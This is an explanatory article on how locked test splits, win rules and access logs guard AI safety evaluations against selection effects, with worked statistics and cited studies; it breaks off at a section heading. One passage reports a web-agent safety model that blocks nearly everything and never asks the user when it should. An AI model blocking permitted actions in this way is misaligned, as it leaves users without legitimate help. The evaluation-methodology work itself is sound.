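# How locked test splits and access logs protect AI safety claims from selection effects

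## What is a locked test split, and what is it for?

A locked test split is a portion of evaluation data that developers set aside before they start building a method and use only after they have fixed both the method and the analysis. It gives an unbiased estimate of how well the method performs, even if developers picked that method out of many. AI safety research needs such estimates because researchers commonly try several versions of a method and publish the best result, which makes the method look better than it is. Statisticians call this bias a selection effect.

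In an invented example, a team wants to stop a chatbot from helping with harmful requests. It tests its current safeguard on 200 harmful requests, and the safeguard lets 20 harmful answers through, or 10%. The team then writes 20 new versions and tests each on the same 200 requests. Version 14 lets only 12 through, or 6%, and the team reports that the new safeguard cuts harmful answers by 40%.

Some of that 40% drop may be real. But even if none of the 20 versions was better than the old one, their counts would still scatter around 20, because 200 requests is a small sample, and the lowest count could easily be 12. Someone who sees only version 14's score can't tell a real improvement from luck. If the team had kept another 200 requests in reserve, it could have run version 14 on those once and published that count instead. A count near 20 would have suggested that the drop to 12 was luck.

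### Training, development and locked splits

Practitioners divide data by what they use it for. They use the training split to adjust the model. If the safeguard includes a classifier (a small model that labels requests as harmful or harmless), the classifier learns from this data. They use the development split to compare and tune versions of the safeguard, and may score versions on it as often as they like. They don't use the locked split for training, comparing or tuning. A careful team also excludes it by default, so that ordinary runs, scripts and AI agents use it only when someone deliberately asks for it.

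Machine learning competitions work in much the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes a public training set, a private validation set used for a ranking that entrants can see, and a private test set for final scoring. The validation set can't double as the final test, even though entrants never see its items, because, as Gal points out, the information "did I do better than before" is enough to overfit, that is, to tune a system to the quirks of particular items. Similarly, the safeguard team could use twenty scores to arrive at a version that happens to suit its 200 requests, without reading any of them. Scoring the same data repeatedly and letting earlier scores shape later attempts is called adaptive reuse.

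Whether a split is a test set therefore depends on how the team uses it, whatever the file is called. The textbook chapter *Data Splitting* reserves the test set for the end of a project and warns that earlier looks make the test data part of model development. Even if the team had called its 200 requests a "test set", they would have become a development split once the team used their scores to choose which version to keep.

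*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by distinguishing two questions. The first is which candidate happened to look best on the sample used for searching. The second is what performance to expect on fresh data if someone runs the same search and deploys whatever comes out. The two questions coincide when there is no search, but they differ once developers reuse benchmark items for tuning. Anyone deciding whether to release a safeguard wants the answer to the second.

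The same data can be a test split for one result and a development split for another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods against ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents optimised for three to five benchmarks per failure and never saw a further, held-out benchmark. On all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The held-out benchmark was a real test of that result, since nobody had used it to pick the method. But the researchers then used it to choose one of the leading methods per failure for further trials, taking the one with the highest held-out score. They write that the held-out benchmark is "therefore a validation set" for that choice. They tested the chosen methods with Petri,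 a tool that audits a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation, because they had selected nothing on it.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls a holdout "a promise about unavailable information" rather than a folder or a column in a table. In his audio project, each row of data held a pair of performances, and no row appeared in both splits. But performance A could appear in both the training pair (A, B) and the held-out pair (A, C), so the splits could still share information.

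Scores on a test set can still be roughly right after people have consulted it many times. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against the same data. It compared the public rankings with the final ones, which came from data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That is reassuring about those competitions, but the comparison was possible only because the organisers had kept back a second set of data.

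### Where the term "lock box" comes from

Some authors call the locked split a lock box. The term comes from neuroscience, where Skocik, Collins and colleagues (2016) proposed it in a preprint, *I Tried a Bunch of Things*. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020) published a revised version, *I tried a bunch of things*, in a journal. They studied the use of machine learning to infer from brain recordings what a person had seen. Researchers in that field commonly used cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the data in two, trains on one part, tests on the other and averages the results. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate as long as nobody changes the analysis to improve the result and then runs it again on the same data. Hosseini and colleagues named this error "over-hyping", after hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher adjusts outside the training process itself.

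Their demonstration resembles the case of the 20 safeguards. They took EEG data (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) and shuffled the labels so that there was no real effect to find. They tried 40 variants of the analysis, kept the best, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. The best variant often seemed to detect what participants had seen, but it gave no reliable detection on the lock box data.

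In a second simulation, an automatic search adjusted the analysis over 400 rounds. A working draft of *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, by Powell, Hosseini and colleagues, gives the results of 16 such runs. All 16 scored significantly above chance on the data the search had used. One also did so on its lock box, which is about what you would expect from noise at a 5% significance threshold.

Hosseini and colleagues coined the term "lock box" because, they argued, researchers use "hold-out data set" inconsistently and readers easily mistake it for an ordinary test set, the part of the data that cross-validation tests on in each round. They also rejected "test set", citing two papers that define it incompatibly. "Lock box" conveys that the data are held in reserve where nobody can access them. The Kaggle analysis illustrates the confusion, since it uses "holdout set" for the data that entrants consulted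 throughout the competition, which is the opposite of what a neuroscientist might expect.

The draft also notes that a lock box shows whether over-hyping has occurred but doesn't prevent it. The safeguard team can still be misled by a lucky score for version 14, but the lock stops them from presenting that score as the result of a fresh test.

### Three faults that a lock treats differently

At least three separate faults can make a safeguard do well in testing and badly in use, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Locking the data is a good remedy for only one of these faults.

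The team in the running example selects on the test data, because it uses scores on certain items to help choose which version to report and then reports those same scores. This can happen without any dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even with a single analysis, if the details of that analysis depended on the data. If a team reads version 1's failures, writes version 2 to fix them and retests on the same requests, the data have shaped what it tests, even though it never ranked 20 candidates. With a locked test split, the test scores don't exist until the team has chosen a version, so they can't influence the choice.

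Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. It can affect even a team with only one version. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, describes the traditional scheme, in which researchers trained a model from scratch on one portion of the data and tested it on the rest, so they knew what the model had seen. Language models train on huge collections of web text whose contents evaluators neither know nor control. A worse model may score higher simply because it "crammed better for the test", as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* puts it. If the safeguard team copied its requests from a public benchmark, the chatbot may have learned to refuse those exact sentences while still answering paraphrases.

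Locking helps keep test items out of the training data if the items are new and stay private, because a web crawl can't collect text that nobody has posted. It can't undo earlier exposure. For example, the team might split a public benchmark at random and lock one half. Both halves were on the web when the chatbot was trained, so both give inflated scores, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

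A locked split also doesn't help when the test data doesn't resemble real use. Suppose all the test requests are single blunt questions in English, while actual users spread a harmful request over ten turns of conversation. A locked split drawn from the same pool will miss those conversations too, however well the team guards it. Gal gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched into a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions but on the road emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the level that US rules allowed. Keeping the laboratory test secret and running it only once would not have revealed the higher emissions.

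According to the Max Planck Institute's essay, image-recognition models ranked largely the same across datasets, but their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. This is a problem for safety work, where the figure itself often matters. Results on a locked split could correctly show that version 14 beats the old safeguard but still give an inaccurate estimate of how many harmful answers users will get.

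The blog post *train test split* (2025) reports a classification by Ben Recht that uses other names for these faults. Adaptive overfitting (looking at the test set too often) corresponds roughly to selection, and contextual overfitting (new data that differ from the old) corresponds roughly to the mismatch with real use. His third kind, statistical overfitting, is the ordinary error of estimating from a finite sample. A lock doesn't reduce that error either, and the team would need more requests to do so.

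### Safety claims and strict held-out wins

A safety claim is a statement that a system or safeguard keeps some harm, failure or dangerous ability below a stated level, for example "Version 14 gives harmful answers to fewer than 8% of requests of this kind." Gal uses a similar measure for an imaginary cooking assistant, which is the share of safety questions on which following the assistant's answer would put someone at risk. "The new safeguard is better than the old one" is only a comparison, because it could be true even if both safeguards were unacceptable.

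One term for the comparison is "strict held-out win", which has no settled definition. Here it means that a method beats the baseline on the locked split, under a rule fixed beforehand, and that the split could not have influenced the method's design. In the running example, the baseline is the old safeguard. Before opening the locked split, the team would have to freeze version 14's code, model, prompts, thresholds and analysis, usually with a cryptographic hash as proof (a short fingerprint of the files that no longer matches if anyone alters them). It would also write down what counts as winning, perhaps at least eight fewer harmful answers than the old safeguard on the same locked requests. It could put that rule in a preregistration, a time-stamped public statement of the hypothesis, method and analysis. If version 14 then falls short, the team can't try version 9 on the same data.

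*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of language models that check AI-written clinical notes for omissions, comes close to this standard. The researchers searched for better prompts by comparing candidates on a small "acceptance split" of 20 consultations. In their third search, they measured the baselines on the held-out data before they began, used that data once more at the end to test the winning prompt, and would issue a new prompt only if it beat its baseline there. For one of their two targets, the winner was 5.2 points ahead on the acceptance split, with 8 wins against 3, which is well within chance (p = 0.23). The improvement disappeared on the 47 held-out consultations, and they issued no prompt for either target. In their first search, they had issued a prompt before discovering the problem, and it produced 21.9% false alarms on new data.

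Other papers use "held-out" more loosely. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI system improves itself step by step, with changes kept or rejected based on their results on a held-out set. Each new change builds on changes that had already passed on the same set, which the paper discloses can inflate false positives. Under the definition above, the later approvals would not count as strict wins. *NS-Copilot* (2026), which describes a system that automates neuroscience analysis, errs on the side of caution. For its held-out evaluation, it switched off the search and the retries, fixed the model in advance and read the test data once. This removes the selection effect entirely but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves untested whether the system would have selected the strongest model.

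A reader who sees "held-out" in an abstract still has to find out who opened the data, how often, and what they did afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues found that authors typically leave the tuning steps out of their methods sections, so readers can't tell from the paper whether over-hyping took place. The lock restricts access to the data, and the access log lets other people judge whether that restriction held. For each opening of the locked split, the log records who opened it, when, with which frozen system, and what result came back.

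## How does choosing the best result inflate a safety score?

When a team reports the best of many scores, it creates a selection effect that statisticians also call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The size of the effect depends on how noisy each score is and how many scores the team chose from.

### The size of the bias

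Suppose that none of the chatbot team's 20 versions is any better than the old safeguard, so each has a true failure rate of 10%. The standard error measures how much a version's score on the 200 requests typically varies around that rate:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

With 200 requests, the errors roughly follow a bell curve. Each version's score is therefore about 10% plus 2.1 points times a standard normal draw, which is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If you take 20 such draws, the lowest is on average 1.87 below zero. So the best version will appear to have a failure rate of about

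10% − (1.87 × 2.1 points) ≈ 6%

That is 12 harmful answers out of 200, the same as version 14's score. An exact calculation that doesn't rely on the bell curve gives an average of 12.5 for the best version. In 48% of such searches, the best version lets through 12 or fewer, although any single version has only a 3% chance of doing so.

When k candidates are equally good, the best measured score is better than the true score by, on average, about the standard error times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. The table applies this rule to versions that all have a true failure rate of 10%.

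| Versions tried | Expected maximum | Best apparent failure rate, 200 requests | Best apparent failure rate, 800 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.7% | 7.3% |

The bias grows quickly over the first few versions and then slowly. Choosing between two versions adds more than half a standard error, while going from 20 versions to 100 adds about 0.6 standard errors. Using four times as many requests halves the bias. To get the same reduction with 200 requests, the team would have to try only three or four versions instead of 20. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues also warn in their working draft that over-hyping gets worse as samples shrink, which matters in fields like theirs where each recording is expensive.

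The bias doesn't depend on the bell curve, which only makes the calculation easier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best of several independent scores from the same distribution has a higher average than a single score, as long as the scores vary. Let F(x) be the probability that one score falls below x. The best of N scores falls below x only if all N do, which has probability F(x) raised to the power N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore less likely than a single score to fall below any such x, so its average is higher.

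Version 14's luck doesn't carry over to a locked split. On 200 fresh requests, its expected number of failures is 20, or 10%, and the count will land between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. This only works if the team scores version 14 alone. If it ran all 20 versions on the locked split and reported the lowest count, the reported failure rate would again be about 6%. *Predicting recovery following stroke*, which tested several learning algorithms on one lock box, points out this problem and says that two lock boxes would be ideal, one for choosing the best algorithm and another for measuring its accuracy.

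### When some versions really are better

Most searches find some versions that really are better, so part of the winner's lead is real. That part is a larger share of the lead when the true differences between versions are large relative to the noise in their scores.

Suppose the true failure rates of the 20 versions vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Noise adds a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.1²), or about 2.3 points. The best of the 20 will then seem to fail about 5.6% of the time, which is 4.4 points better than average. But real differences account for only 18% of the variance in the scores, so on average only 18% of that lead is real, and the winner's true failure rate is about 9.2%. The team would report a 44% cut in harmful answers when the real cut is about 8%.

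If the true differences between versions are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is real. The winner then seems to fail 4.4% of the time but actually fails 7.2%. So it still makes sense for the team to pick the version with the best score, though it can't use that score to estimate how well the version works.

### False wins

Many papers report whether an improvement is statistically significant instead of, or alongside, its size. At the usual 5% level, a candidate no better than the baseline has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. With 20 such candidates and independent tests, the chance that at least one of them "wins" is

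1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, such a search produces one false win. If the team reports only that one, readers see an ordinary significant result.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 versions then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false win back to about 5%. For the chatbot team, if we treat the old safeguard's failure rate as known to be exactly 10%, the uncorrected test calls for 12 or fewer harmful answers and the corrected one for 8 or fewer. Version 14 passes the first and fails the second. (A cut-off of 12 is slightly stricter than the 5% level, because counts come in whole numbers. That is why the chance of a false win in this example is 48% rather than 64%.)

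To apply this correction, readers need to know how many candidates the team tried. They can't learn that from a paper that describes only version 14.

### Passing with no failures

Safety results often take the form "no failures in 300 attempts." A system that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent requests without a failure. Evaluators can therefore treat 300 attempts without a failure as evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

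This reasoning assumes the team tested only one system. If it tested 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes with no failures is about 63%. The team could then report a perfect score for a safeguard that would give about 1,000 harmful answers to 100,000 harmful requests.

To bring that 63% back down to 5%, the team would need about 600 requests per version instead of 300. Or it could test the winning version on 300 locked requests. If that version's true failure rate is 1%, the test has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

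### Versions tested on the same requests

The figures for 20 versions assume independent errors, as if the team had drawn new requests for each version, but it used the same 200 requests every time. Some requests are hard for any safeguard, and if the sample happens to contain few of them, all 20 versions get better scores. That shared luck doesn't favor one version over another, so it doesn't add to the selection effect.

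If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two versions, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 seems to fail about 7.2% of the time, instead of 6% if the scores were independent. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible if the versions' instructions differ by only a sentence or two, the figure is 8.7%. The figures for independent scores are therefore upper estimates of the bias when versions tend to fail on the same requests.

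Correlation leaves the average number of false wins at one per 20 candidates, but the false wins tend to occur together. Suppose the team measured the old safeguard only once, on 200 requests, and compared every new version with that measurement. Many versions would seem to beat the old safeguard if it had an unlucky run, and probably none would if it had a lucky one. With this shared measurement, the chance of at least one false win is about 34%, even if the errors are otherwise independent.

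The zero-failure case has the same limit. If all 20 versions failed on exactly the same requests, testing 20 would be no different from testing one, and the 63% chance would drop to 5%. For real versions, the chance will usually be somewhere in between.

### Where selection enters a safety evaluation

So far the team has chosen only among versions of the safeguard. It makes many other choices too, and any of them can have the same effect if it makes them after seeing scores:

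- The test requests. After reading the failures, the team may decide that some requests were ambiguous and remove them. If it doesn't look as hard for ambiguous requests among the successes, the failure rate falls.
- The judge model, a language model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Judges disagree about borderline answers, so three judges can give three failure rates for the same set of answers.
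- The threshold. If a classifier gives each request a risk score, the team has to decide how high a score must be before the chatbot refuses. It can choose the value that happens to separate these particular requests best.
- The attack set. A safeguard may resist role-play but not requests in translation. Leaving out the translated requests improves its score.
- The metric. The team could count any harmful answer, only severe ones, or only requests that succeed at least twice in five tries.
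- The random seed, which fixes the random choices a language model makes when it writes an answer. Five runs of the same safeguard on the same requests can give five different counts.
- The stopping point. A team that checks the result after every 50 requests can stop when it looks good.

Together, three judges, three thresholds and five seeds give 45 possible scores for a single version of the safeguard. The scores overlap heavily, so they don't amount to 45 independent attempts, but they still give a researcher plenty to choose from. A researcher can select on the score without calculating all 45, for example by changing the judge only because the first result looked wrong.

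Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. Researchers may try 20 attacks on a safeguard and report the success rate of the best one. They have good reason to look for the strongest attack, because a real attacker would use it. But the chosen attack's measured success rate is still too high on average, and they would need to test it on fresh requests to estimate the rate properly.

Selection also happens between teams. If 20 teams each test one safeguard and only the team with a significant result publishes, the published figure has the same bias, even though each team ran only one test. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues cite this "file-drawer effect" in their draft as a reason published accuracies in brain imaging may be severely inflated. Locking every team's test split wouldn't prevent it, because the selection happens after the splits are scored.

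### Simulations with shuffled brain data

The formula gives the expected size of the bias in an idealised case. Hosseini and colleagues measured the bias in simulations using real recordings, where the candidates' errors were correlated. They shuffled the labels, so any score consistently better than chance had to come from selection.

In each of the 1,000 runs of their first simulation, the researchers used data from 12 randomly chosen participants to choose a method and put data from the other 12 in the lock box. The 40 candidates were four types of classifier, each with ten settings for how closely it could fit the training data. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

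The winning candidates averaged 0.516 on the data used to choose them and 0.500 on the lock box, where they did no better than candidates picked at random.

A bias of 0.016 is small, about half of what 40 independent attempts would have produced. The lock box scores had a variance of 0.0002, or a standard deviation of about 0.014. The expected maximum of 40 standard normal draws is 2.16, so with independent errors the winner would have scored about 0.53 on average, a bias of about 0.03. The actual bias was smaller, presumably because all 40 candidates analysed the same recordings and made many of the same errors.

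Even a small bias can produce a convincing result. Hosseini and colleagues show one hand-picked run in which the winning candidate seemed to identify what participants had seen, even well after the image had disappeared. Working memory researchers look for that pattern. It was statistically significant on the data used for selection but not on the lock box data.

Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method and the noisiest of the four types of classifier, also seems to have gained the most, as expected from the formula. Its median gap between the two sets of data was 0.018, compared with 0.013 to 0.015 for the other types. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers found that simple classifiers' scores varied more, so they came first and last about twice as often as complex ones.

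Their second simulation ran a much more extensive search. The classifier used 64 frequency bands of the brain signal, and a genetic algorithm adjusted the weight of each band. In each round, the algorithm scored ten sets of weights, kept the best, and made ten slightly altered copies of it for the next round. It scored 4,000 sets over 400 rounds. Because each round built on the scores from the last, this was adaptive reuse as well as selection from a list.

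This search gave a significant result in all 16 repetitions, but on only one of the 16 lock boxes. The researchers tested significance in a standard way, by shuffling the labels another 1,000 times and checking how often the classifier did as well by chance. But they kept the final weights fixed each time, as an ordinary analyst would, and didn't repeat the 400 rounds of search. The test therefore measured how surprising the score would be if the method had been fixed in advance, which it hadn't. A p-value in a safety paper has the same weakness if its calculation leaves out the search that came before it.

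*Machine learning for medical imaging* calls this "overfitting by observer" and illustrates it with an earlier version of the same work. It notes that a private test set reveals the problem in competitions, but published studies often have no such check.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The ratings measure user preference rather than safety, but choosing the best result inflates them in the same way.

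Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. The public data didn't seem to include tests of unreleased models, so they also ran a script on the site from January to March 2025. It collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each anonymous model who had made it. Leading up to Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Providers could test many variants at once and didn't have to publish every score.

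The researchers couldn't measure how much Meta gained because they couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the effect. In the simulation, testing 20 variants from a family with an average rating of 1200 and keeping the best raised the expected top rating by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. Under the winner's curse formula, these figures imply very different spreads in the variants' ratings, with a standard deviation of about 27 points for the first and about 65 for the second.

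They also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The second pair shows what a provider might gain in practice, but we can't tell how much of the gap is luck and how much is a real difference in quality.

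LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen variance and had nothing to do with actual ratings. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It denied that the policy was secret or favoured large companies, saying it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants, as capacity allowed.

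Both sides have a stake in this. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

I think LMArena is right about the simulation, because its result depends almost entirely on the variance the researchers chose. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so some of the 50 points come from finding a better model. LMArena makes a similar point when it says a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

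The reply about confidence intervals is weaker, because a provider that publishes only the higher score benefits from the ordinary noise that separated the identical copies. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 20 identical copies would gain about 20 points on average. More votes would reduce that gain, which may be why LMArena's figure is lower. With four models inside a gap of 17 points, even a gain of 11 could change a model's rank.

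LMArena's best argument is that the bias fades as a model collects new votes after its release. These votes work like a locked split because they didn't influence the choice of variant, so a rating based on them alone would remove the selection effect completely. But if the site pools old and new votes, a model with 2,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 from after its release would keep about half of its original inflation. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

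New votes also help only if they are for the same model. According to the developer Simon Willison, the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, so its rating was for a model that the public couldn't use.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also change rankings. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its provider tested several variants privately and the other provider submitted just one. The same could happen if a regulator compared two companies' safeguards by their published failure rates. The researchers recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Readers could then count the attempts behind a rating and correct for them.

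## How is a locked split built and used, step by step?

A team makes most of the important decisions about a locked split before it sees any locked scores. It starts by deciding what result would count as a win, because that determines how much data it has to set aside. It then divides the data, keeps the locked part out of ordinary work, develops on the rest, freezes one candidate, scores it once on the locked part and publishes the result.

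### Deciding what counts as a win

A win rule is a written condition that the candidate has to meet on the locked split. The chatbot team's rule could have five parts:

- Baseline: the old safeguard, run again on the same locked requests with the same version of the chatbot.
- Metric: the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, according to one named judge model with a fixed prompt. If the judge returns no usable label, the answer counts as harmful.
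- Margin: the measured failure rate falls by at least 2 percentage points.
- Interval: the 95% confidence interval for the fall lies entirely above zero.
- Limits on losses elsewhere: the new safeguard refuses at most 2 points more harmless requests than the old one.

The margin and the interval prevent different mistakes. Suppose the team required only a margin of at least eight fewer harmful answers on 200 requests. If the two safeguards were equally good but failed on unrelated requests, the new one would still meet that margin by chance about 11% of the time. An interval accounts for that noise. On a very large test, though, the interval could lie above zero for an improvement too small to matter, and the margin rules that out.

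The margin should also be smaller than the improvement the team hopes for. A safeguard with a true 4-point advantage will lead by eight answers out of 200 on average, so it would fall short of an eight-answer margin a little under half the time.

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents redesign the software of systems that navigate buildings, answer questions about their surroundings or handle objects. They froze the selected designs and ran most of them, along with their baselines, three times on episodes that the search had never used. They called a gain "certified" if its p-value was below 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero, and "directional" otherwise.

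Three redesigns of a navigation system gained between 5.1 and 6.6 points, and all three gains were certified. Two redesigns of a question-answering system gained 4.0 and 3.3 points, but the intervals ran from about −3 to at least +9.7, so those gains were only directional. A redesign of another navigation system gained 4.0 points during the search but lost 9.0 points on the held-out episodes, with an interval from −15 to −3.

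The two labels let the researchers report a promising result without claiming to have confirmed it. I would want a stricter rule for a decision about releasing a safeguard, because theirs has no margin and applies the 5% level separately to each of seven candidates.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) shows how to calculate the interval when two systems run on the same tasks. The researchers ran each system three times on each task and averaged the results. They then drew random samples of tasks from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the systems on each sample. The spread of those differences gives the interval. Over 1,442 tasks from three benchmarks, their system beat one alternative by 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.3. When each benchmark was analyzed separately, only one of the three intervals excluded zero. A win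 rule therefore has to specify whether the candidate must win on the pooled tasks or on every benchmark.

These intervals cover variation between tasks but, as the paper points out, not variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each configuration only once.

### Limiting losses elsewhere

A rule that counts only harmful answers would reward a safeguard that refuses every request, because its failure rate would be zero. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a low error rate came with a strong preference for blocking. In its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, a model decides whether a web agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or block it. One model wrongly carried out only 0.08% of unsafe actions and correctly blocked 99.9% of the actions that the policy prohibited, but it never asked the user when asking was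 correct.

The chatbot team has to lock some harmless requests as well as harmful ones to measure such losses. It should also compare each limit with the unfavourable end of the interval. Otherwise, a safeguard could pass just because the test was too small to reveal the loss.

An average can hide bad individual cases too. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated neural circuits, accepts a candidate only if both its average performance loss and its share of failures stay within limits on held-out data. For one walking circuit, the average loss over 32 held-out draws was 0.017, well below the limit of 0.05, but the loss on the worst draw was 0.332. If the chatbot team cares most about a few severe harms, it should set a separate limit for those harms.

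### Working out how many requests to lock

The team hopes to show that harmful answers have fallen from 10% to 6%. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each safeguard gets its own requests, the usual formula for the number per safeguard is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power. The team needs about 1,440 requests in total. With 200 requests per safeguard, it would have about a 31% chance of detecting the improvement.

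Even 720 requests per safeguard may be too few if the team plans around its best development score, because that score is inflated. In the earlier example, the best of 20 versions seemed to fail 5.6% of the time, but its true rate was about 9.2%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9.2% would take about 21,000 requests per safeguard.

Pairing usually reduces the number. In a paired test, the team runs both safeguards on the same requests and compares them request by request. If both refuse a request, or both give a harmful answer to it, that request doesn't favour either safeguard. Only the requests on which they disagree do. If d is the share of requests on which they disagree, the team needs about

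(1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.04²) ÷ 0.04²

The old safeguard fails on 10% of requests and the new one on 6% in every row of this table. The rows differ in how often both safeguards fail on the same request.

| Only the old safeguard fails | Only the new safeguard fails | Both fail | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 720 |
| 7% | 3% | 3% | 480 |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 290 |
| 4% | 0% | 6% | 190 |

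In the top row, the two safeguards' failures are unrelated. Pairing still saves requests there, because the team runs both safeguards on the same 720. In the bottom row, the new safeguard fixes some of the old failures and adds no new ones, so 190 requests are enough. Most new versions of a safeguard are edits of the old one, so I expect them to share many failures. The team can check this in a pilot on development data.

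These figures assume that the requests are independent. If they come in groups of m similar requests, the team has to multiply the required number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the within-group correlation of the differences between the two safeguards. For groups of nine with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5, so 290 requests become 1,450. Variants of the same request are therefore a poor substitute for new requests.

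### Dividing the data by source or family

Similar requests also cause trouble if they are divided between the development and locked splits, so the team should put each family of related items entirely in one split.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, created development and test splits for a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a mistake. They used one language model to draft items and another to filter and standardise them, producing 360 "trap families", each around one misconception. Each family has nine versions, which combine three levels of student confidence with three kinds of pressure, such as "my notes say I'm right". They assigned 108 whole families to the development split and 252 to the test split, in the same proportions for each of six subjects. They used the development split to refine the grading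 rubric and kept the test split for the main results.

If they had instead assigned the 3,240 dialogues one by one, with the same 30% going to development, about 96% of the families would have had versions on both sides of the split. A developer who tuned a tutor on one version of a physics misconception could then have raised its score on the other versions without improving how it handled new misconceptions.

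What counts as a family depends on the claim. For the chatbot team, it might be every paraphrase and translation of one harmful request, or everything that one person wrote. If the team wants to claim that its safeguard resists new kinds of attack, it should lock whole kinds of attack, which usually makes the test harder. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks whether a cited passage supports an AI agent's claim. The program wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims on an ordinary held-out split, and 9.4% on a split made of types of error excluded from calibration.

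### Removing near-duplicates and recording the item list

Grouping by family catches the relationships the team knows about. To find others, the team can search for requests that are identical, ignoring capitalization, spacing and punctuation. It can then compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and have someone read the closest pairs across the two splits. When the team finds a match, it should delete one copy or move both families to the same split.

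SafeWebWorld grouped examples by scenario before splitting them, then searched for exact and semantic overlap between the splits and found none. Simple clues such as single words and templates still helped to predict the right decision, so a model could gain from learning the benchmark's phrasing. Items built by the same process can resemble each other even when a duplicate check finds no copies.

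This is also the time to remove faulty items. One reviewer inspected all 3,000 SafeWebWorld test records before the researchers froze the set. The chatbot team could bias the result by removing items after seeing locked scores.

The team then gives every item a permanent identifier and writes the identifiers, requests and labels to a file. It hashes the file with a standard function such as SHA-256 and records the result. If it hashed only the identifiers, someone could later edit a request without changing the hash. It also shouldn't publish a separate hash for each label, because anyone could hash the words "harmful" and "harmless" and see which matches.

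A short script can compare the identifiers in the two splits and stop with an error if any appears in both. Running it before every training run takes almost no effort and catches overlap introduced when people add data to the development split.

### Storing the labels apart

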